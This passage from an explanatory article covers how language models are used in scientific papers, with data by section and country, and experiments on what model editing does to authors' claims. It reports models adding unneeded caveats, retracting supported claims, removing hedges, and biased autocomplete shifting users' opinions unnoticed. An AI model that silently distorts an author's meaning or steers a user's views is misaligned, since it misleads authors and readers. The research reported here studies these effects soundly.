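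### Which parts of a paper

Because sections differ in length, the fairest comparison uses the random 255-word passages that Holzwarth and colleagues took from each one. These are their estimates for papers from December 2025:

| Part of the paper | 255-word passages | Whole sections |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 67% | 68% |
| Introduction | 59% | 63% |
| Methods | 32% | 54% |
| Results | 46% | 58% |
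| Discussion | 68% | 78% |

A passage from a Discussion was twice as likely to show signs of language model use as one from a Methods section. The two sections have similar median lengths (1,179 and 1,270 words), so length can't explain much of the difference between them in the right-hand column either. The large gap between the two columns for Methods suggests that authors used models on some passages but not others.

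Part of the difference may be an artefact of the method. The calculation assumes that nearly every assisted passage contains at least one marker word. That is fair for a Discussion, where "potential" and "crucial" fit easily, but a polished account of how a laboratory stored its blood samples might contain none. The true figure for Methods passages could therefore be higher than 32%. Still, Liang and colleagues used a different method and found a similar pattern in computer science, with more model-written text in abstracts, introductions, related-work surveys and conclusions than in sections on methods and experiments. Astronomy fits the pattern less well, since Saad and Ting saw marker words rise by a similar factor in every section.

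The difference matters for objectivity because a model's errors are easier to check in the Methods section than in the Discussion. In the Recife trial, the Methods section would state that the team randomly assigned 120 adults and measured them after twelve weeks. If a model garbles this, a co-author can compare the sentence with the trial's records and correct it. The Discussion would explain why blood pressure fell, whether the programme might help other patients and how the result fits with earlier trials. No results table settles those questions, so the choice of wording is itself a judgement, and a co-author can check a fluent paragraph against little except their own opinion.

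Dmitry Kobak, one of Holzwarth's co-authors, also worries about other sections. In Wang's report he calls help with the Results a cause for concern because models sometimes invent data, and says that models' biases could distort how introductions present the prevailing view of a field. Holzwarth says in the same report that working out one's thoughts while putting them into words is part of doing research. On that view, an author who has a model draft the Discussion may skip some of the thinking. The argument is much weaker when a model only polishes a version the author has already written.

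### What researchers ask the tools to do

Some surveys that separate polishing from drafting, including the largest, find polishing much more common, but others find almost no difference. Holzwarth and colleagues collected the results of several, including surveys by *Nature* and the publisher Wiley, published in 2025, and one of researchers on the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The respondents answered between late 2023 and spring 2024.

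| Survey | People | Improving language | Translating | Writing new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | 816 | 50% (fix grammar or rephrase) | not listed | 21% (draft paragraphs from ideas) |
| Wiley | 1,043 | 38% (proofreading and editing) | 40% | not listed |
| *Nature* | 5,229 | 28% (edit a paper) | 8% | 8% (write the first draft) |

The share who translate with a model is five times as high in the Wiley survey as in the *Nature* survey, probably partly because the questions differed. *Nature* asked about translating one's own paper, whereas Wiley asked about "help with translation", which could include reading other people's work. In the two surveys in the table with a question about new text, two to three and a half times as many people used a model to improve their language as to draft. The true gap may be smaller, because researchers have more reason to conceal that a model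 wrote a first draft than that it corrected their punctuation.

In two other surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues list, about as many researchers used language models for writing as for editing. Among 226 medical researchers, 8% used a model for writing and 8% for revision and editing. Among 2,021 researchers listed in the Scopus database, 16% used one for "synthesizing drafts" and 17% for proofreading them.

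All these surveys are more than two years old. Wiley's newer survey gives a figure of over 70% for mid-2025, but it can't settle the matter because its category of writing assistance combines copyediting and translation.

Authors who disclose in their papers that they used a language model mostly say they used it to polish their writing. Saad and Ting read 513 such statements in astronomy papers, and in almost all of them the stated purpose was grammar, clarity or language editing. But authors choose whether to disclose, and they are more likely to mention a use that nobody objects to.

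Records of actual use don't depend on people's memory or candour. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. According to the technology outlet Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) ("What do scientists do with AI?"), reading and learning accounted for 28%, and writing and communication for 27%. Reading can also feed into writing when a model's summary of the literature ends up in a paper's introduction.

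Many scientists also used the model before they had anything to write up. Zhidongxi reports that 68% used it to explore or refine research ideas. In about 23% of these messages they asked it to propose research questions, and in about 36% they asked it to improve an idea they already had.

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of requests, and more often when the request called for greater scientific expertise. Other answers may also have been checked, since an author can correct a paragraph in the manuscript without going back to the chat. According to Xu's 2026 news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* ("580,000 ChatGPT messages reveal how scientists use AI"), about 45% of the 251 participants who also answered a survey said that checking or correcting the answers took time and limited their value.

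The participants had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the study shows how enthusiasts divide their use of models, but not how many scientists use them. A program sorted the messages by task. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages, so the sorting couldn't be checked by hand. The study covers seven fields in the natural sciences, engineering, computing and mathematics, and leaves out medicine, the social sciences and the humanities.

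*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, combined data from 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models and a survey of over 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used some form of AI every day. It too lists preparing manuscripts among the main uses of general-purpose models, along with analysis and coding. OpenAI and Google both have a commercial interest in showing that scientists find their products useful. This casts more doubt on their reports of hours saved than on the finding that scientists write with these tools.

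### The language barrier

Most scientific journals with an international readership publish in English, so a researcher who grew up speaking Korean or Portuguese has to do extra work to publish, such as paying a translator or editor, or spending weeks on prose that a native speaker would write in days. Language models do this work quickly and cheaply, and the country figures suggest that many researchers use them for it.

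Holzwarth and colleagues estimated language model use for each country in 2025, assigning each paper to the country of its first author's institution. They used the same 251 marker words for all countries and also recorded how many papers contained at least one of them in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

| First author's country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated use, 2025 |
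|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Brazil | 82% | 94% | 63% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| USA | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| UK | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| All countries with mostly native English speakers | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% |

The estimates for English-speaking countries are less certain than the others. Nearly all British papers already contained one of the words, so the British estimate depends on the few that didn't and has a standard error of 7 percentage points. That error is far too small to explain the gap between 28% and 85%. He and Bu also found faster growth in countries where English is not the main language, with the largest increase in China.

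Language doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. Japanese papers contained marker words about as rarely as South Korean ones in 2022, which suggests a similar need for help, yet estimated use in 2025 was 30 points lower in Japan. An institution's country only roughly indicates its researchers' native language. Many researchers in Britain and the United States grew up speaking another language, so the difference between native and non-native writers may be larger than the difference between countries.

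By 2025 the gap in vocabulary between the two groups of countries had almost disappeared. In 2022, 92% of papers from English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere contained at least one marker word. In 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Holzwarth and colleagues call this a strong linguistic convergence, but the two groups were bound to look alike on this measure once nearly every paper contained a marker word. Papers from elsewhere also passed the 2022 level of English-speaking countries, so their authors didn't simply catch up with the English of that year. Both groups moved towards the vocabulary of the models.

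Models may also be making some older academic words less common. In the MDPI articles, "thus" fell from 58.6% of full texts in 2021 to 52.8% in 2025, and "moreover" from 3.9% to 2.0%. Thelwall and Kousha had included both because, according to a chatbot, models overuse such words. They suspect that models use these words less often than scholars do and so bring academic English closer to everyday standard English.

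Language models are a real gain in fairness for authors who struggled with English, but the authors who depend most on a translation are also the least able to judge it. A Brazilian researcher with limited English may not notice that a translation uses "can lower" where they meant "may lower", whereas a native speaker who asks for the same polish would probably catch the change. The tool that removes a bias against these authors could therefore also make their claims fit the evidence less closely.

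### Fairness and access

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint repositories and concluded that using language models speeds up researchers' output and reduces barriers for non-native speakers of English. If so, more researchers from outside the English-speaking world should be publishing. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, looked for signs of this in 69,209 papers on health informatics, the study of how medicine uses data and computing. They trained a classifier to distinguish original abstracts from versions that a model had rewritten, then used it to sort the papers published after ChatGPT's release into assisted and independent ones.

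The groups differed most in who wrote the papers. Assisted papers more often had a first author at an institution outside the English-speaking world, and were somewhat more likely to come from low- and middle-income economies and to involve collaboration across continents. Each covered fewer topics and stayed closer to the typical language of its topic, but cited more references from a wider range of subjects. Assisted papers were cited about as often as the others over equal periods after publication, and they appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

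Feng and colleagues argue that editors should judge manuscripts by their quality instead of trying to detect model use. The citation results are evidence against the idea that assisted papers are simply worse, although citations measure attention more than soundness. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer reference list isn't necessarily better, because a model can just as easily suggest papers that have little to do with the argument.

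The finding about authorship is harder to interpret because software that labels individual texts can mistake the English of non-native writers for a model's. Any such errors would put more papers from outside the English-speaking world into the assisted group. The researchers set a strict threshold to limit these errors, but the strict threshold also leaves an unknown number of assisted papers in the independent group.

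Even with perfect labels, the comparison would show only that researchers outside English-speaking countries use models more, which the country estimates already showed. It can't show that models brought new people into publishing, since those researchers might have published anyway with a paid editor. A better test would be whether their share of all papers rose faster after 2022 than before. That test would also need rejected manuscripts, which databases of published papers don't contain.

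Language models may also favor researchers who already have advantages. Feng and colleagues point out that access to the best tools varies between researchers and institutions, so a well-equipped group could draft, revise and submit faster than a poorer one and extend its lead each year. Someone who writes without a model would have to compete on speed as well as quality.

Language model use does not simply rise with wealth. Siler found more model-influenced writing at lower-ranked institutions, and the 2025 estimates from Holzwarth and colleagues are 69% for India and 78% for Iran, far above the American figure. They also cite a 2025 study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, whose title reports that researchers use ChatGPT more for science in countries that prohibit it. So neither low budgets nor bans have kept most publishing researchers away from models. These estimates come from published papers,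 though, so they miss researchers who couldn't get access to a tool and gave up on publishing in an English-language journal.

Counts of marker words also can't show whether an author used a free chatbot or an expensive subscription, and the inequality may now lie in that difference. Companies have begun to offer free access. Zhidongxi reports that 20,000 researchers from 33 countries joined the pilot of OpenAI's free plan, and that the next round was to cover up to 150,000 people on a first-come, first-served basis. That would give a strong model to researchers who couldn't pay for one, at least in eligible countries and for as long as OpenAI offers it.

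## What a model does to an author's claims when it edits them

Marker words can show that models helped with a large share of papers, but not what happened to any particular claim. For that, researchers need the same passage before and after an edit, so they run experiments. In one small test the models strengthened the claims in every revision, while in a larger one the newest model often took back claims that the authors had made. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the researchers asked the models to do and what they counted.

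One can test whether an edit has kept the meaning by looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out (*Same Change, Different Meaning*, 2026). If an AI editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the original and contradicts the rewrite, although nobody has taken a new measurement. The test works even if nobody knows the true value. It also works in the other direction, to find claims that an edit has made too weak. Suppose the Recife team writes that blood pressure fell more in the walkers than in the comparison group, and a model changes this to "may have fallen more". The new sentence allows for no difference, which the team's measurements rule out.

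Most researchers use rougher measures, such as counting hedges or having a second model compare the original and edited versions. A measure that covers only added caveats or only deleted hedges will miss changes in the other direction.

### Revising a paragraph to survive review

When authors ask recent versions of GPT, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, to make a paper hold up under review, the models often narrow the authors' claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the models were correcting overclaims or writing defensively for an imagined reviewer.

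The study used 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers that had appeared online before ChatGPT's release. Some of the paragraphs explained what was new or listed the paper's contributions, and others analysed results or discussed their meaning. Each of twelve models received a paragraph, one sentence about where in the paper it came from, and a request to revise the paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". The models received nothing else from the paper, so they could not check whether a table elsewhere in it supported a claim. Eight of the models were GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, and the other four came from other developers.

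The researchers counted *ungrounded qualifications*, which are sentences that limit or question a claim when nothing in the model's source material supports doing so. Examples include saying that some gains "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion, raising a confounding factor the authors never mentioned, and limiting a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. The researchers didn't count limitations that the authors had already stated.

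They also compared each of the 482 claims in the original paragraphs with its counterpart in the rewrites. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted if the rewrite denies that the original claim holds or that the authors have shown it.

A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the labelling without information about who had written each text. To check its accuracy, the researchers planted sentences whose correct labels they knew. The model correctly flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations.

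These are the results for most of the models, with a plain request to polish the paragraph for comparison:

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, polishing | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, revising for review | Claims softened, revising for review | Claims retracted, revising for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
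| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The number of ungrounded qualifications rose with each recent GPT generation, and GPT-6 Astra added nearly one per hundred words. It was also the only model that often retracted claims, doing so at least once in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. The researchers ran GPT-5.1 and later versions with more reasoning effort than the older ones, which may explain some of the trend.

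One paragraph came from a paper on ALTI, a method for identifying which parts of an input influenced a model's output. The authors wrote that the method's better results on some datasets were "expected since these datasets are simpler". In its edit, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret". GPT-5.5 kept the explanation and added only a phrase restricting the main result to "the evaluated configurations".

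A model editing a single paragraph might qualify claims simply because it lacks the evidence for them, so the researchers also tested drafting. For each of 16 papers, they had a model compile a fact sheet with the method, the setup and every reported result, including those where a rival method did better, but without the authors' interpretations. The twelve models then wrote paragraphs from these sheets, and the request didn't mention reviewers. The models differed less than they had in editing, but GPT-6 Astra still added the most ungrounded qualifications, with at least one in every discussion paragraph. Missing results can't explain these qualifications, because the sheets included every reported result.

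### How the request changes the result

The researchers then kept the paragraphs the same and varied the request in nine ways. For this they used five GPT versions and Claude Opus 5.5, though only GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 received the last two requests in the table. All the prompts forbade new results, numbers or citations. These are the figures for GPT-6 Astra:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
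|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal technical report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Revise it to maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Revise it to hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | 33% | 5.8% |
| Revise it to address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |
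| Revise it to be scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Revise it so that each claim is as strong as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

For every polishing request, all six models kept the level of ungrounded qualifications close to that of the original text. Asking them to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and led even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 to add qualifications. Asking for the best chance of acceptance had much less effect, although the stakes for the author are the same. The models therefore seem to respond mainly to likely criticism, and much less to how badly the author wants the paper accepted.

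The last two requests don't mention reviewers. Liao, Huang and colleagues added them because the polishing prompts and the review prompts differed in two ways, and the models might have been responding to the word "revise". The request for scientific accuracy produced about 80% as many ungrounded qualifications from GPT-6 Astra as the peer-review request did, and just as many retractions. This counts against the idea that the model is only writing for a reviewer. Any request to check the claims produces most of the behaviour, and naming a reviewer's concerns adds more.

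An author who cares about objectivity might well use the last request in the table. It produced fewer ungrounded qualifications than the other requests for a check, and half as many retractions as the request for accuracy. GPT-6 Astra still softened 31% of the claims under it. The request was to match each claim to the evidence, most of which the model couldn't see.

The effect grew much stronger when the models reviewed their own work. In each of three rounds, a model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.3%, GPT-5.5 10.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 1.2%. One group of authors had written that their network had better stability properties, which the revision changed to "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability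 properties". By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Three rounds of polishing, by contrast, left the claims nearly unchanged.

Some of this is due to the setup. The prompt said that no new experiments were possible, so a model that had just criticised a claim had few options other than weakening it. A real author could have answered the criticism by running another analysis or pointing to a result elsewhere in the paper.

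### Whether the retractions were justified

Retracting a claim makes a paper more objective if the authors had overclaimed, and less objective if they hadn't. To find out which, two PhD students read the full papers and judged what GPT-6 Astra had done to 58 claims when it was asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The labelling model had marked 46 of the claims as retracted. GPT-6 Astra had kept or softened the other 12, which were mixed in so that the students couldn't tell which were which. The students worked separately and didn't know which model had written the text.

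Both students found that GPT-6 Astra had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and they disagreed or chose other answers on the rest. They judged all 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted by the paper to be warranted, and all 4 changes to claims that both considered supported to be unnecessary. Both students called 18 of the changes retractions. They judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary, and none affected a claim that both had found supported.

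The ALTI retraction was one of the warranted ones, because the paper never separates input length from other features of the datasets. The students judged other changes unnecessary, including one about plain-language summaries of research articles. The authors had found that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified more than others, and their readability scores confirmed it, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

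On this evidence, most of GPT-6 Astra's retractions brought the text closer to what the papers could support. This is impressive for a model that saw one paragraph at a time, though probably less impressive than it looks. Eight of the 18 retractions were of explanations for a result, which authors often haven't tested. A model that retracts every explanation will often be right without understanding the paper.

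The check also suggests that the headline figure of 7.9% is too high. The labelling model marked 46 of the claims as retracted, but both students saw a retraction in only 18, and at least one of them did in 28. The students would probably call many of the others softened. They looked only at rewrites for a reviewer's concerns, and the 7.9% comes from the peer-review request. The claims were mostly ones that GPT-6 Astra had altered, so they can't show how often computer scientists overclaim in general.

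The added qualifications did less well. The students judged 60 of them, from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification isn't false, but a careful reader learns nothing new from it, often because the authors had already hedged the claim. The typical added caveat therefore took up space and made the authors look less sure than they were, though it didn't misstate the evidence.

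### Who likes the caveats

Authors may keep such caveats if they expect reviewers to like them. Liao, Huang and colleagues asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to act as reviewers and score paragraphs from 1 to 10. They compared versions that four models had polished with versions the same models had revised to address a reviewer's concerns. The revised versions scored higher for all four models, by 0.7 to 1.3 points overall. For GPT-6 Astra's versions, the soundness score rose by 1.84 points. That increase could be fair, since the reviewers judged soundness partly by whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, and the revised versions claimed less.

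To test the effect of the caveats, the researchers had another model delete only the ungrounded ones from 144 of the revised paragraphs. The AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 on average, and their soundness scores by 1.12. Scores fell most where the deletion removed the most words, so some of the drop may reflect lost content. Even so, the AI reviewers appear to have rewarded the caveats themselves, although the students had found most of the ones they checked redundant. The finding applies to disclaimers that are whole phrases or sentences, and may not hold for small hedges such as "may".

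Human readers reacted differently. Four senior PhD students in computer science read GPT-6 Astra's versions of 20 paragraphs, seeing either the polished or the revised version of each. They found the revised versions harder to read, rating the effort of understanding them 3.60 out of 7, against 2.55 for the polished ones. They also rated the authors as less certain of their claims, at 3.38 out of 5 against 4.35. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the caveats didn't stop them from understanding the text. With only four readers, this is weak evidence.

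If these preferences hold more widely, an author who revises a paper until it passes AI review will add many caveats that slow human readers down and tell them little.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from language-processing papers of 2022, using prompts like those their colleagues and students used, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty experts compared 200 pairs of original and improved passages. They tended to find the improved ones clearer and, less strongly, more exciting. They preferred them only very slightly on trustworthiness, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Text that is more exciting but not clearly more trusted isn't obviously a gain for objectivity, since the excitement came from the model and not from the results. Miletić and Falk also noticed that the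 model often removed references, which makes claims harder to check.

### When models make claims bolder

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, found the opposite of defensive writing. They propose rules for writing papers with a chatbot, under which a person has to approve each claim and link it to evidence. To test the part about revision, they wrote three paragraphs of results from invented data, with suitable hedges, and asked two models to make them "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". GPT-4o mini revised each paragraph ten times, and GPT-5.2 revised each one five times.

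A program then compared each revision with its original. It counted a revision as drifted if the model had added a number that wasn't in the data, added superlatives or promotional words, or removed hedges. All 45 revisions drifted. GPT-4o mini added 54 superlatives and removed 96 hedges in 30 revisions. GPT-5.2 added only 2 superlatives in 15 revisions but removed 55 hedges, more than three per paragraph.

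The result is striking, but all 45 revisions come from the same three paragraphs, so they are far from 45 independent tests. A revision counted as drift if it lost even one hedge. A program that counts words from a list will also record a hedge as removed when the model has replaced it with a cautious phrase that isn't on the list. Jha and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

*Paper Pilot* used only three invented paragraphs, but a larger study had similar results. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 sentences reporting real scientific findings from fields including biology, computer science and psychology. They asked for a paraphrase of each sentence and, separately, a version written as a newspaper report. Another model judged whether the original or the new sentence expressed more certainty. Human raters agreed with each other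 rather poorly on this question, but the model came closer to their average judgement than a typical single rater did.

Even plain paraphrasing changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of the sentences, depending on the model. Over the two tasks, three of the five models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. When the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 whole abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The figures for abstracts are less reliable because the researchers haven't checked their method for judging whole documents against human raters.

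### Why the experiments disagree

*Defensive Writing* and *Paper Pilot* both used GPT-5.2. When Liao, Huang and colleagues asked it to polish a paragraph, it added almost no ungrounded qualifications, but when they asked for a paragraph that would survive review, it softened 24% of the claims. When Jha and colleagues asked it for something more compelling, it deleted hedges from every paragraph. Because the model was the same, these differences come mostly from the rest of the setup.

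How a model changes an author's claims depends partly on the wording of the request. Asking for a "compelling" text invites stronger claims, whereas asking for one that "holds up under peer review" invites safer ones. But wording can't be the only cause, because the models in the study by Belem and colleagues raised the certainty of claims when the researchers asked only for a paraphrase.

The effect of editing also depends on the starting text. *Paper Pilot* used paragraphs with plenty of hedges, so there was a lot to remove. The paragraphs in *Defensive Writing* came from published papers whose authors were arguing for their own methods, and they contained hardly any of the qualifications that the researchers counted. In the study by Belem and colleagues, all the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most cautious sentences and lowered that of 20% to 50% of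 the most confident ones. Some movement in both directions is inevitable, because a very cautious sentence can hardly become more cautious. But each model also seems to pull text towards its own usual level of confidence, which for most of them is fairly high. If so, the same model could make a cautious claim more confident and a confident one more cautious under the same instructions.

The studies also use different measures, which may matter most to authors who only ask for polishing. Liao, Huang and colleagues counted what the models added and which claims they softened, retracted or dropped. They also recorded whether a claim had become stronger, but they give no figures for it. Their data therefore support the conclusion that polishing adds no defence, but not that it leaves claims unchanged. If GPT-5.2 had deleted a "may" from a tenth of the paragraphs, their published results wouldn't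 show it. *Paper Pilot* has the opposite gap, since its program looked for signs of overclaiming and could not detect added caveats.

Models also differ in how they change certainty. When Belem and colleagues tried larger models on the newspaper task, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15% of sentences and lowered it in about 31%, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in about 24%. GPT models from that generation on may lean towards caution, which fits the steady rise in softened claims in *Defensive Writing*. Nobody outside the companies can tell what in the training causes this. Belem and colleagues tested one explanation, that models strengthen the claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

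The evidence so far suggests that polishing tends to remove hedges, that requests to check claims tend to add caveats, and that GPT-6 Astra adds far more caveats than other models. In *SciZoom* (2026), hedges in published machine learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if most authors ask only for polishing. No one has yet run a decisive experiment, which would give the same current models cautious and confident paragraphs, ask them to polish each paragraph and, separately, to check its claims, and count how often the claims became stronger or weaker.

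Instructions reduce these changes but don't eliminate them. *Paper Pilot*'s evidence rules stopped the models from adding any superlatives and cut the share of drifted revisions to 63% for GPT-4o mini and 60% for GPT-5.2. All the remaining drift seems to have come from lost hedges. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty, the share of paraphrased sentences that changed in certainty fell from 51% to 40%. The remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced out, but an accurate average is little help to an author whose own sentence has changed, so authors still have to compare each claim with the original.

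### Essays that changed their conclusions

An edit can also change which side a text takes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on this with essays. In the first, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of those 55 used it little or only for information and advice. The rest had it generate much of the text.

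Another model then classified each essay by the side it took. The proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied as everyone else. Light users' essays resembled those written without a model.

Participants were randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, but those with access chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and they would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing heavy users with the control group therefore can't show how much of the difference the model caused.

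In the second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the editing. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of revision, ranging from general improvement to minimal edits and grammar corrections only. They could then compare the models' revisions with the students'.

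The students made small changes in many directions, while all three models made larger changes in much the same direction. Measured by software that represents the meaning of texts as points in space, the models moved the essays towards a region where none of the students' own essays lay. This happened even with the grammar prompt. Models asked for minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removes the "I" of someone arguing from experience.

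Part of that shift is only a change in style, since this kind of software also reacts to different wording of the same idea. The individual examples are more worrying. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country wasn't ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and gain their advantages. The student had never set that condition, which takes the advantages for granted. The direction of the shift depends on the topic, as the edited essays on self-driving cars became more favourable to them, while those on money became more neutral.

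It's unclear how much of this carries over to research papers. The students were writing opinion pieces, with no results table to limit what a model could plausibly say, and the three models were small and are now well behind the best ones. Experiments on real papers are more reassuring about light editing. The six models in *Defensive Writing* softened between 3% and 11% of claims when polishing and retracted almost none. Liang and colleagues' proofreading test is also reassuring, since it barely changed their usage estimates.

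The Discussion section of a paper, where authors seem to use models most, has much in common with an opinion piece. If the Recife team wrote that the programme was promising but perhaps not worth its cost, a model could drop the "perhaps" or the whole reservation, and the results would still be correct. To see whether professionals would be more careful than essay writers, Abdulhai and colleagues looked at machine-written peer reviews at a large AI conference. These reviews gave papers scores about a point higher than human reviews did.

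### Whether writers notice

These changes would matter less if authors caught them, and the best evidence on whether they do is again from opinion writing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on political propositions as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of the three, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were tiny.

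Some of the unedited paragraphs may have been good, so the figure doesn't prove that the writers overlooked mistakes. But the writers had set out their own positions minutes before, and some of the models had only a number between 0 and 100 to work from, so it would be surprising if three quarters of the paragraphs had captured the writer's view exactly. Scientists have more reason to be careful, since their names stay on their papers for years, but participants in the OpenAI study of academic scientists asked for a check or a correction after only about a third of their requests. A missing "may" is also very hard to spot when an author reads a rewrite without the earlier version next to it.

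### Assistants that shift their users' views

A writer might fail to object to a changed claim because the model has changed their mind. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student, tested this effect. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text as they typed, and the researchers had biased it for or against social media. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with it. Afterwards they were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

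*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the finding to more serious issues in two larger experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an assistant made biased suggestions. The questions included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, the participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most hadn't noticed that it was biased.

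Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias in an AI's suggestions, before or after they wrote, didn't stop their attitudes from shifting. The suggestions also had more effect than showing people pre-written arguments. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion write the biased view themselves, and psychologists have long known that writing in favour of a position can change what the writer believes.

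*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes in more detail how this might work. The participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the opinionated assistant determined which ideas they saw, so they never judged the ones it left out. The study isn't a strict test of cause and effect, and its conclusions apply most clearly to assistants designed to take a side.

Scientists rarely write papers with chatbots instructed to favour one explanation of, say, a blood-pressure trial over another. A researcher who has spent a year on the trial also probably holds firmer views about it than a survey participant holds about standardised testing. The experiments tested suggestions that appeared while people typed, which is closer to drafting than to editing. So the size of the effect in research is unknown and may be small.

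The filtering could happen without deliberate bias. If the Recife team asks a model why blood pressure fell, and it suggests fitness, weight loss and better sleep, they will probably discuss those three and choose the one that fits best. They may never consider that the walkers knew they were in the walking group and so might have changed other habits, such as eating less salt. A co-author reading the Discussion can check the reasoning about sleep, but nothing in the text suggests that another explanation is missing.

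## Hedging, promotion and sameness in published papers

If models change authors' claims in everyday use as they do in experiments, the change should be visible in published papers. Researchers who counted words in collections of up to 17 million papers found fewer hedges in most collections of abstracts, more promotional words almost everywhere, and more passages that resemble recent work. All three trends began before ChatGPT, so it is hard to judge how much the models added to them.

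### Fewer hedges in abstracts

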